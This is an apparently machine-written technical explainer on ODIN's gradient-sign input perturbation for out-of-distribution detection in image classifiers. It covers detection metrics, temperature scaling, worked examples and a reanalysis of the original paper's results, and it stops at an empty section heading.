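# Gradient-sign input perturbation for out-of-distribution detection, and when it helps or hurts

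## What does the method do to an input?

Gradient-sign input perturbation is a preprocessing step for out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike a classifier's training data. Before a detector scores an image, the step moves every value in the image up or down by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's confidence. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* as one half of a detector called ODIN, hoping it would raise confidence more for images like the training data than for other images. The other half, temperature scaling, rescales the classifier's outputs.

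Detectors like this exist because a classifier has a fixed list of classes and picks one of them whatever the input. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) describes a model for recognising certain skin lesions that will still name a lesion when it is given an image of a different skin condition in the clinic, or a photo with no lesion in it. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another distribution, usually one with classes that the training data lacked. The terms are relative to the classifier, so a photo of a car is OOD for an animal classifier but ID for a vehicle classifier.

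### Confidence as a detector score

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one per pixel for each of red, green and blue. The network uses them to compute one number per class, called a logit, which can be any size. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and people usually call its probability the classifier's confidence.

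Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using that confidence directly as a detector score. This score is called maximum softmax probability, or MSP, and it is still the baseline for newer detectors. Any number that tends to be higher for ID inputs can be a detector score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the rule as g(x) > τ, which classifies an image x as ID if its score g(x) exceeds the threshold τ and as OOD otherwise. With a threshold of 0.7, the detector classifies the image above, which scores 0.844, as ID and an image that scores 0.6 as OOD.

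A classifier's confidence is a bad guide if taken at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and got an average confidence of 91%. MSP can still work as a detector, because detection only requires real digits to score higher than noise, and they mostly did.

### Reading FPR95 and AUROC

How well a score separates the two groups depends on where the threshold sits, and there are two common ways to deal with that.

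FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With 20 ID images, the detector accepts 19 at this threshold. If 3 out of 10 OOD images also score above it, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better. Some papers instead report the complement, "TNR at 95% TPR", which would be 70% here.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the fraction of pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input has the higher score, so it needs no threshold. If three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.4, the ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 83%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. On the noise that received 91% confidence, MSP's AUROC was 90%.

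Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers disagree about which inputs count as "positive" when computing FPR95. Liang and colleagues use the ID inputs, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 methods, treats the OOD inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags at a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. For one simulated detector with an AUROC of 85%, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues got an FPR95 of 46% under one convention and 80% under the other. AUROC is the same under both conventions, so it is safer to compare across papers.

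The ID-positive version has the practical advantage that its threshold depends only on ID inputs, so someone deploying a detector can set the threshold without knowing what OOD inputs will turn up. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that benchmarks often fit a new threshold to each OOD data set, while a deployed detector has only one threshold.

### Near and far, new classes and new styles

Benchmarks class OOD data as near-OOD if it closely resembles the training data and far-OOD if it hardly does. CIFAR-10, for example, is a set of small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a classifier trained on it, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 (other classes, but the same original collection of images) and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, and sets of digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD.

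ImageNet has a thousand classes, which made resemblance too hard to judge by subject, so data sets were sorted into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" therefore partly means "hard to detect" for ImageNet. Far-OOD data isn't always easier to detect than near-OOD data. MSP's AUROC for an ImageNet classifier is 76% on near-OOD data and 85% on far-OOD data, but for a CIFAR-100 classifier it is 80% on near-OOD and 78% on far-OOD.

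*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) instead distinguishes semantic shift, which means new classes in the same style of image, from non-semantic shift, which means known classes in a new style, such as a sketch of a dog when the training data had only photographs of dogs. Hsu and colleagues count the sketch as OOD. Zhang and colleagues, who use the term covariate shift, count such images as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog. A detector that flags every sketch would do well by the first standard and badly by the second, so its measured performance depends on which standard is used.

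### An attack run backwards

The perturbation uses the gradient of a score with respect to the input, which is a list of the rates at which the score changes when each input value alone increases slightly. If the entry for some pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one sweep backwards through the network, called a backward pass. Training uses the same procedure to work out how to change the network's weights, but this method keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

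Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had used this gradient to fool classifiers. Their fast gradient sign method computes

x + ε sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

where J is the training loss, y is the true label, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1 or −1. For an ordinary classifier the loss is minus the logarithm of the true label's probability, so a step that raises the loss lowers that probability. The number ε is the step size, the amount by which each value changes.

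The method uses only the sign of the gradient because it limits the change to each value to ε. If the loss were a linear function of the input, the change that raised it most within that limit would move every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, even values with a small gradient. An image has thousands of values, and their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues work this out for a linear model: with n input values and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn. Moving 3,072 values by 0.001 each shifts the output about as much as moving one average value by 3, which is three times the whole range from black to white. In their best-known example, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, changed the class that GoogLeNet gave to a photo. On handwritten digits, a much larger step of 0.25 gave a simple softmax classifier an error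 rate of 99.9%.

Liang and colleagues adapted this step to raise a class's probability instead of lowering it. They use the class the network already predicts, so they need no label. In the headline comparison of their ICLR 2018 paper, they report an FPR95 of 4.3% using temperature scaling and perturbation together, down from 34.7% with MSP.

ODIN has two formulas. One is the softmax with a temperature T:

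Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Here fᵢ(x) is the logit of class i, and the softmax score S(x; T) is the largest of the Sᵢ. At T = 1 this score is MSP. ODIN usually sets T to 1000, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal. The logits 3, 1 and 0 now give a top probability of 0.3339. This does not by itself harm detection, because the threshold can be set at 0.3338 as well as at 0.7. Detection depends on how the score ranks different inputs, and temperature can change that ranking.

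The other formula is the perturbation:

x̃ = x − ε sign(−∇ₓ log S(x; T))

It has two minus signs, and they cancel. Reversing every entry of a list reverses every sign, so sign(−v) is the same as −sign(v), and the formula becomes

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Each input value moves by ε in the direction that raises the score S. The formula describes this less directly, as a step that lowers −log S, which makes sense alongside the code because −log S is the ordinary training loss with the predicted class in place of the true label. The logarithm doesn't change the step's direction, because it only divides the gradient by S, which is positive. Hsu and colleagues omit the logarithm and write the same step for any detector score.

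For one image the whole procedure runs like this:

1. Run the image through the network and read off the logits (a forward pass).
2. Note the predicted class. Dividing the logits by T doesn't change which one is largest.
3. Divide the logits by T, compute −log S for the predicted class, and run a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Move each pixel value by ε against the sign of that gradient.
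5. Run the altered image through the network, divide the new logits by T, and take the largest softmax probability.
6. Compare it with the threshold. Above it, the image counts as ID; at or below it, as OOD.

The method perturbs every image because it is not yet known which ones are in-distribution (ID). The detection threshold must be set on perturbed ID images, since the perturbation raises their scores too. The perturbed image is used only for detection. If the detector accepts the input, Liang and colleagues classify the original image, so the network's predictions and its accuracy on ID images don't change.

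### One step by hand

Suppose an "image" has just three values, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.2), and a classifier has two classes, A and B, with these logits:

f_A = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

f_B = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃

For this input, f_A is 2.5 and f_B is 1.5, so the model predicts A, with probability 0.731 at T = 1. The gradient of log S is (1 − 0.731) times the difference between the two rows of weights, (2, −3, −1), which is roughly (0.54, −0.81, −0.27). The method uses only the signs of these values, (+, −, −).

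With ε = 0.01, the altered input is (0.91, 0.19, 0.19). The logits become 2.54 and 1.48, so the gap between them grows from 1.00 to 1.06, and the score rises from 0.731 to 0.743. If A were the true label, the fast gradient sign method would move the input in the opposite direction, to (0.89, 0.21, 0.21), and the probability of A would fall to 0.719.

At T = 1000, the same step raises the score from 0.500250 to 0.500265. The gradient is more than 500 times smaller than before, but the method uses only its sign, so raising the temperature doesn't change how far the input moves.

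### The units of ε

How much a given step size changes an image depends on whether the step is applied to raw or normalised pixel values. Raw values run from 0 to 1. Networks usually take normalised values, which are computed by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. For CIFAR images the standard deviations are about a quarter (63.0/255 for red, 62.1/255 for green and 66.7/255 for blue), so a change of 0.01 in a raw pixel is a change of about 0.04 in the normalised input.

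*ODIN*, the code that Shiyu Liang wrote for the paper, takes the gradient with respect to the normalised input and divides its sign by the standard deviations used for normalisation. With ε = 0.0014, a value recommended in the code for several OOD data sets, each normalised red value moves by 0.0057, which is 0.0014 in the original pixel. So the paper's ε is in raw pixel units. An 8-bit image has steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so the recommended change is roughly a third of a step, too small for an ordinary image file to store. The largest ε in the paper's search, 0.004, is about one step.

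Without the division, the same ε = 0.0014 would change raw pixel values by only a quarter as much. Other implementations leave the division out and add ε times the plain sign to whatever input they receive. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, the division is an option that is off by default, and the default ε is 0.05. On normalised CIFAR images, that default changes raw pixel values by about 0.012, nearly nine times the 0.0014 above.

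The libraries also differ from the paper in less visible ways. By default, both follow the gradient of the predicted class's logit alone, while the paper's gradient also takes the other classes into account. In the example by hand, this reverses the change to x₃. Its weight in f_A is positive, so the library step raises it, even though this increases f_B more, and the gap grows only to 1.04. pytorch-ood also scores the altered image without temperature scaling. With its default loss, the temperature setting therefore has no effect on the result, because dividing a logit by 1000 doesn't change the sign of its gradient. "ODIN with ε = 0.0014" may therefore refer to noticeably different detectors in two papers, depending on the code used.

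### The running cost

MSP needs one forward pass, which the classifier has to make anyway. ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass, or two if the software also computes weight gradients, which ODIN doesn't need. ODIN therefore takes roughly three to four times as much computation as MSP for every input, including the familiar ones that make up most of the traffic in many applications.

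The method also needs gradients, so it requires the network itself, software that can backpropagate through it, and enough memory to hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. MSP needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it works even with a model on someone else's server. PyTorch, which all three pieces of code use, has an inference mode that saves time and memory by not tracking gradients, and pytorch-ood has to switch it off.

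The perturbation accounts for all of this extra computation. With ε = 0, ODIN reduces to the temperature-only control, a single forward pass with the logits divided by T. The detectors library runs this version by default.

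## Why might raising confidence separate the two kinds of input?

If the perturbation raised every score by the same amount, the detector would make the same mistakes with a higher threshold. Detection improves only if ID scores tend to rise more than OOD scores. Liang and colleagues argue that they do, because the score has a larger gradient at a typical ID image, so the same small change to the pixels raises it more.

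### How far one step raises the score

Let g be the gradient of log S at some input, with one entry gₖ for each input value. For a small enough step, the change in log S is roughly the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its input value. The method changes value k by ε sign(gₖ), so that value contributes ε gₖ sign(gₖ), which is ε|gₖ|. No contribution is negative, and adding them up gives

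log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a list's entries. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it treats the score as a straight line over the step.

In the worked example above, the gradient is (0.54, −0.81, −0.27), so its 1-norm is about 1.61. With ε = 0.01, the formula predicts that log S will rise by 0.0161. It actually rises by 0.0158, from log 0.731 to log 0.743.

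### When two inputs change places

Suppose an OOD input wrongly scores higher than an ID input by a gap d, and the score's gradient has 1-norm G_ID at the ID input and G_OOD at the OOD input. The step raises the two scores by about εG_ID and εG_OOD, so it puts the pair in the right order if

ε(G_ID − G_OOD) > d

In an invented example, an ID input scores 10.0 and has a gradient norm of 2000, while an OOD input scores 10.5 and has a gradient norm of 1000. With ε = 0.0014 in raw pixel units, the ID input gains 2.8 and reaches 12.8. The OOD input gains 1.4 and reaches 11.9, so the ID input now scores higher, as it should. Any ε above 0.0005 would have been enough, because that is the score gap of 0.5 divided by the gradient norm difference of 1000.

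If the OOD input instead has a gradient norm of 2500, it gains 3.5 and reaches 14.0, and its lead over the ID input grows from 0.5 to 1.2. No step that raises scores can put the ID input ahead in this pair. A step that lowers scores would, leaving the ID input at 7.2 and the OOD input at 7.0. Chen and colleagues take OOD scores to be the more sensitive ones, so they build a detector that lowers scores.

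The step can also misorder pairs that were in the right order. AUROC improves only if the step corrects more pairs than it misorders. A larger average gradient for ID inputs doesn't guarantee that, because the ID inputs with large gradients might be the ones that already score highest. The step would then widen the score gaps in pairs that were already in the right order.

A small step can reorder inputs only if their scores are similar, so it matters most how the gradients compare among those inputs. This comparison also doesn't depend on how one writes the score. For example, replacing the score with its logarithm multiplies the gradients of two equally scored inputs by the same positive factor, so the larger gradient stays larger. For inputs with different scores, such a change can reverse which gradient is larger without changing the ranking of the inputs.

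### Why a linear classifier gains nothing

In a linear classifier with two classes, the score depends only on the margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus the other one. If w is the difference between the two classes' weights, a step of size ε adds ε‖w‖₁ to every input's margin. Inputs predicted as class A and class B move in opposite directions, but both move away from the boundary. Because every margin grows by the same amount, the inputs keep the same ranking by score for any step size and any temperature. In the example worked by hand, w is (2, −3, −1), so a step of 0.01 adds 0.06 to every margin.

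The same step is effective as an attack on such a classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a step of 0.25 in raw pixel units raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Taking the same amount off every margin works as an attack because the attack only has to push the true class's margin below zero. It has no effect on a detector that compares margins with one another, since they all shift equally.

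In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) built a two-dimensional data set on which a linear classifier fails completely as a detector. One ID class clusters around (−10, −10) and the other around (−2, −2), while the OOD points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The boundary runs between the two ID clusters, so every OOD point lies further from it than any ID point and gets higher confidence. MSP's AUROC is therefore 0%. Adding the same amount to every margin would leave the AUROC at 0%.

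With three or more classes, the step can raise a linear classifier's confidence by different amounts for different predicted classes. At a high temperature, the gain is still the same for all inputs with the same predicted class, so the step can only shift the scores of one predicted class relative to another. That would help if OOD inputs happened to be assigned to classes with small gains, but there is no general reason to expect this.

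In a two-class network, then, any benefit must come from non-linearity, and with more classes most of it probably does too. This is compatible with the straight-line approximation, because the method needs a network that is nearly linear over one step but has different slopes at different images. Many image classifiers combine linear operations with ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. As long as a step doesn't change which ReLUs output zero, the logits change exactly linearly. Inputs elsewhere have a different set of ReLUs outputting zero, and so have different slopes.

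### The gradients that Liang and colleagues measured

Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and computed the 1-norm of the gradient of log S. At T = 1000, the CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than the images in most of the OOD data sets. They then averaged the norms of images with the same softmax score, which is the comparison that matters for whether images change places in the ranking. ID images again tended to have larger gradients, and the pattern was similar at T = 1. They plotted the same averages for two Wide ResNets, another common type of classifier, and described the pattern as a general property of neural networks.

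That is direct but fairly narrow evidence for the premise. All three networks were trained on CIFAR-10, although the paper also reports detection results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. An average at each score also doesn't show how much the two groups overlap, which matters because a detector has to judge individual images. The word "most" matters too, because for LSUN (crop), a set of small patches cut from photographs of scenes, the paper's tuning chose ε = 0 on all three CIFAR-10 networks, so no step size tried beat leaving the images unchanged.

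Results with another score offer some support. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) gives the classifier an extra output, trained to estimate the classifier's own confidence. A gradient-sign step to increase this estimate raised it more for ID images than for OOD images.

It is much less clear why ID images should have the larger gradients. Liang and colleagues point to research on adversarial examples, which shows that tiny changes to ordinary images can change the softmax score a lot. But that research only establishes that the score is sensitive at ID images, not that it is less sensitive at OOD images. Liang and colleagues themselves call for a better understanding of the pattern.

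### What a high temperature does without any step

ODIN's temperature changes the ranking of inputs even with ε = 0, so its effect is easy to confuse with that of the perturbation. Write Δᵢ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the top class's term gives

S = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−Δᵢ/T)

The predicted class has a gap of 0 and contributes 1 to the sum. At T = 1, a class with a gap of 1 contributes 0.37, and a class with a gap of 10 contributes 0.00005. So MSP depends almost entirely on the other classes with the smallest gaps, and widening a gap from 10 to 20 barely changes it.

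At a high temperature, exp(−Δᵢ/T) is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T, and every gap counts in proportion to its size. With N classes the score becomes

S ≈ 1 / (N − (N − 1)U₁/T)

where U₁ is the mean gap between the top logit and the others. The score rises with U₁, so ranking inputs by S at T = 1000 is nearly the same as ranking them by U₁. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this as turning the softmax score back into a score on the logits. The survey also notes that calibration, which adjusts probabilities to match how often the classifier is right, uses a much milder temperature. A score of 0.334 at T = 1000 isn't meant as a 33.4% chance of anything.

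Two invented inputs to a three-class network show how the order can change. The ID input has logits 10, 9 and 0, and the OOD input has logits 6, 3 and 3.

| | ID input (10, 9, 0) | OOD input (6, 3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps to the top logit | 1 and 10 | 3 and 3 |
| Score at T = 1 | 0.731 | 0.909 |
| Mean gap U₁ | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Score at T = 1000 | 0.3346 | 0.3340 |

At T = 1 the ID input scores lower than the OOD input because its second-largest logit is close to its largest. At T = 1000 it scores higher because its third logit is so far below the largest. The order switches at a temperature between 3 and 4. This couldn't happen with only two classes, because each input would have only one gap between logits, and a larger gap would give a higher score at any temperature.

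Liang and colleagues found logits much like these. For a CIFAR-10 photo of a dog, the DenseNet's "dog" logit was close to its "cat" logit but well above the logits for vehicles. For an image from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was large and the others were close together. This makes sense because some classes resemble each other more than others, and a dog looks far more like a cat than a truck.

In their analysis, the score at a fairly high temperature follows U₁ − U₂/(2T) up to constants, where U₂ is the mean of the squared gaps. ID images tended to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. But among images with the same U₁, they also tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores and hurts detection. Raising T shrinks the U₂ term until it is negligible, after which raising T further has no effect. They also prove that with ε = 0 the detection error approaches a constant as T grows. In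 their experiments, the benefit levelled off at about T = 100.

### What a high temperature does to the step

Temperature also determines which logits the perturbation acts on. Differentiating log S gives

∇ₓ log S = (1/T) Σᵢ pᵢ (∇f_ŷ − ∇fᵢ)

where ŷ is the predicted class and pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i at temperature T. The term for the predicted class is zero. The others have weights that add up to 1 − p_ŷ, where p_ŷ is the confidence.

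At T = 1, this total approaches 0 as confidence nears 1. With a confidence of 0.9999, the weights add up to only 0.0001, so even logits that change steeply with the input give a tiny gradient. The log score cannot exceed 0, and a very confident input is already close to that limit. At T = 1000 in a ten-class network, each probability is about 0.1 and the weights add up to about 0.9 for every input, so an input that had a confidence of 0.9999 at T = 1 can gain as much as any other. The factor 1/T shrinks all the gains by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

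A small gain near the ceiling isn't necessarily a disadvantage. In the two-class linear classifier, a confident input gains much less probability than an uncertain one, but their order never changes because scores near the ceiling are also closer together. In practice, though, rounding can make confident inputs tie, because in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, a top logit that leads all the others by much more than 17 gives a probability of exactly 1.

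Chen and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind for ODIN's poor results on the OpenOOD benchmark. They write that the step tends to add false confidence to near-OOD inputs while leaving the already high confidence of ID inputs unchanged. This is plausible at T = 1 but less convincing at T = 1000, where no input's confidence is near the maximum. If the step does harm there, a likelier reason is that near-OOD inputs have gradients at least as large as those of ID inputs.

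Temperature also changes the direction of the step. At T = 1, the classes with logits closest to the predicted class's have nearly all the weight, so the step mainly raises the predicted class's logit relative to theirs. For the invented input with logits 10, 9 and 0, the class with logit 0 has almost no influence on how the pixels change. At T = 1000, both other classes have about equal weight, and the step increases the mean gap U₁. An experiment that changes both temperature and step size therefore changes the ranking before the step, the gains and the direction. Isolating the perturbation's effect requires keeping T fixed and comparing the detector with its temperature-only control.

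### Why the step has to be small

The straight-line formula becomes inaccurate if the step is too long. With ε = 0.5 in the worked example, it predicts that log S will rise by 0.81. Since log S starts at −0.31, that would give a probability of 1.64, which is impossible. The actual probability rises to 0.982, and log S rises by only 0.30.

In that example, only the softmax is nonlinear, and it has the same shape for all inputs, so the ranking doesn't change. In a deep network, the logits are also nonlinear functions of the input, and their curvature differs between images. Doubling ε doubles the gain that the gradient predicts but roughly quadruples the leading error in the prediction. After a large enough step, a large gradient at the original image no longer indicates a large gain. Liang and colleagues observed that a very large ε made detection worse, and they think the likely cause is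 the higher-order terms that the gradient prediction leaves out.

A long step can also change an image so much that the network's confidence means very little. When Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.25 to attack a deeper network for handwritten digits, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. ODIN's step has a different aim, but the result shows that a network can give very high confidence to images unlike its training images.

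The step size ε must exceed d/(G_ID − G_OOD) to correct a given pair, but it must also be small enough for the two gradients to approximate the change in scores well. For some pairs, no step size meets both conditions.

### Which inputs have the larger gradients?

Several later papers describe the opposite of what Liang and colleagues measured. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) states that OOD inputs often have larger gradients with respect to the input, and it treats a large gradient of the loss for the predicted label as evidence that an input is OOD. At the same temperature, this is the gradient ODIN uses, apart from its sign. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes ODIN itself as following the intuition that OOD inputs may be more sensitive.

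Some of the evidence on sensitivity concerns quantities that ODIN doesn't use. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses a model's estimate of how probable the image itself is, and predicts that the gradient of the estimate's logarithm will be larger at atypical images. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how sharply the loss curves when the network's weights change. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, their measure of the sharpest curvature was about 203 on ID data, 1,228 on near-OOD data and 3,417 on far-OOD data. These differences are large, but ODIN depends on the slope with respect to the pixels, not the curvature with respect to the weights.

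Temperature probably explains part of the rest. At T = 1, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p_ŷ, which is usually smaller for ID inputs because the model is more confident on them. So OOD inputs can have larger gradients overall, even if ID inputs have larger gradients than OOD inputs with the same score.

The same reversal shows up in gradients with respect to the weights. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, looked at the gradient of −log S with respect to the weights of a network's last layer, at T = 1. It tended to be smaller for ID images. One can work out why. The last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers h, called features, that the earlier layers produce. The 1-norm of this gradient is

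(2/T) ‖h‖₁ (1 − p_ŷ)

and at T = 1 the confidence term makes it small for most ID images. At T = 1000, 1 − p_ŷ is almost the same for every image, so the norm depends on ‖h‖₁ alone. Huang and colleagues found that ‖h‖₁ tends to be larger for ID images. Raising the temperature should therefore reverse which group has the larger gradients, without any change to the network or the images.

### Do gradients add anything to features and outputs?

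Huang and colleagues turned weight gradients into a detector called GradNorm. It replaces the predicted class with a target that gives all C classes equal probability, and it uses the size of the resulting last-layer gradient as the score, with a large gradient counting as a sign of an ID input. They show that at T = 1 this score equals

(1/C) ‖h‖₁ Σⱼ |1 − C pⱼ|

which is a feature term multiplied by an output term that measures how far the probabilities are from equal. For an ImageNet classifier and four OOD data sets, GradNorm had an average AUROC of 86.3%. The feature term alone had 74.7% and the output term alone 81.7%, so the product was better than either.

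The formula can be computed from a forward pass alone, without a gradient. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) concluded that gradient-based detectors work because of the features and outputs, and don't particularly need gradients. They tested seven gradient scores on all six pairings of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. GradNorm had an average AUROC of 90.6% and the best gradient score reached 92.6%, but GradNorm's output term alone reached 93.5%. On ImageNet the outputs alone were not enough, but ‖h‖₁ times the energy score (the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits) averaged 87.9%, compared with 86.4% for GradNorm.

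This is a strong case against GradNorm's gradients, but it applies only partly to ODIN. Igoe and colleagues list ODIN among the methods that use gradients, but they tested only gradients with respect to weights. A last-layer weight gradient splits into features and outputs because the last layer is linear. The gradient with respect to the pixels passes back through every layer and depends on how the features change when the image changes. Two images with identical features and outputs can therefore have different pixel gradients. So pixel gradients could hold information that the features and outputs lack, and Igoe and colleagues allow that gradients might contain something useful.

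Liang and colleagues compared images with equal scores and gave evidence that the gradient carries information beyond the score. They did not compare images with equal feature norms, so the larger gradients of ID images might partly reflect larger feature norms, which a detector could measure without a backward pass.

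## How much did the perturbation add in the original experiments?

Larger gradients at ID images are useful only if the perturbation improves detection beyond what a high temperature already achieves. In ODIN's headline result, FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. Temperature scaling accounts for 28.1 percentage points of that drop, and the perturbation added only 2.3. The perturbation helped more on other data sets, but on one it made detection worse.

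### The set-up

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the detector on a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet in *Principled Detection of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the first version of the ODIN paper. They trained one copy of each network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 4 to 5% of test images, and the CIFAR-100 networks misclassified 20 to 22%. A later version of the paper added a narrower, 40-layer Wide ResNet and a small network for handwritten digits.

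The ID inputs were the 10,000 CIFAR test images. Most of the OOD images came from three photo collections: Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), LSUN (ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and kitchens) and iSUN (more scenes). The networks take images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the "resize" sets contain whole photos shrunk to that size, and the "crop" sets contain random patches cut from the photos. Tiny ImageNet and LSUN come in both forms, and iSUN only in the "resize" form. Two sets of random noise, one Gaussian and one uniform, bring the total to seven OOD sets.

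For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on 1,000 held-out images and tested on the rest. The August 2020 revision of the paper lists ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 evenly spaced step sizes from 0 to 0.004 (all step sizes here are in raw pixel units). Some of the chosen values, such as 0.0005, aren't on that list, so the earlier searches must have used other values too.

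This way of tuning favors ODIN, since someone deploying a detector rarely has a thousand examples of the OOD inputs it will receive. It also means that the main results could hardly show the perturbation making detection worse. If every nonzero ε did so on some OOD set, the search would select ε = 0.

### The headline and the weaker results

FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with Tiny ImageNet (crop) as the OOD set. MSP already ranked most pairs of in-distribution and OOD images correctly, with an AUROC of 95.3%, which rose to 99.1%. With the 28-layer Wide ResNet instead, FPR95 fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%, and AUROC rose from 92.9% to 94.2%.

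For that Wide ResNet, Liang and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID. It fell slightly on two of the three sets of resized photos, for example from 91.7% to 91.2% on iSUN, and didn't change on the third, LSUN (resize). So ODIN helped more at the 95% threshold than it did overall.

Detection was harder on CIFAR-100. The DenseNet's FPR95 fell from 82.5% to 58.2% on Tiny ImageNet (resize) and from 84.9% to 64.9% on iSUN, which still leaves most OOD images accepted. On Gaussian noise, its FPR95 stayed at 100%. AUROC rose from 30.5% to 45.9%, which is still worse than chance because the noise scored higher than the real photographs more often than not. But the Wide ResNet's FPR95 on Gaussian noise fell from 28.3% to 0%.

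### Taking out the temperature

All of these results compare ODIN with MSP, so they change the temperature and the step size together. The temperature-only control comes from a separate experiment, in which Liang and colleagues tested whether settings tuned on one OOD set would work on the others. They tuned on each set in turn and tested on all seven. For the CIFAR-10 networks, tuning on LSUN (crop) gave T = 1000 and ε = 0, so the results with that tuning set are the control.

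For the DenseNet, every other tuning set gave ε = 0.0014. Its FPR95 on the five sets of photos was:

| OOD set | MSP | T = 1000, ε = 0 | T = 1000, ε = 0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (crop) | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet (resize) | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the reduction in false positives in every row. But the perturbation's share looks small partly because temperature scaling comes first and leaves few errors to remove. On the three sets of resized photos, the perturbation removes about half of the remaining false positives, which is a real gain for anyone who already uses a high temperature. On the two noise sets, it lowers the false positive rate from the control's 0.4% and 4.5% to zero.

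On LSUN (crop), the perturbation instead raises FPR95 from 8.1% to 13.8%, so the detector accepts 70% more OOD images than with temperature scaling alone. The likely reason is that the perturbation relies on gradients being smaller on OOD images, and Liang and colleagues name LSUN (crop) as the exception to this usual pattern for the DenseNet. The harm on the one set where the pattern failed is decent evidence that smaller gradients on OOD images explain the gains on the other sets.

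These figures are only approximate. On LSUN (resize), the DenseNet's FPR95 with the perturbation is 4.8% in the transfer experiment and 3.8% in the main results, apparently at the same settings. On LSUN (crop), the 2020 revision lists both 11.4% and 13.8% for what should be the same detector. The perturbation's 2.3-point gain in the headline case is about as large as the second discrepancy, so it's weak evidence of any benefit. The gains of 5.6 to 7.4 points on the resized photos are more convincing.

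The 2020 revision also changed the tuning. Liang and colleagues tuned only on iSUN and used the resulting ε = 0.0014 for every OOD set with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, which is closer to how someone would have to deploy a detector. But the main results still compare ODIN only with MSP, so they don't show that the perturbation hurt detection on LSUN (crop). ODIN lowered FPR95 there from 39.3% to 11.4%, but without the perturbation FPR95 would have been about 8%. The harm is much smaller by AUROC, which was 98.2% without the perturbation and 97.9% with it.

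### The Wide ResNet, step by step

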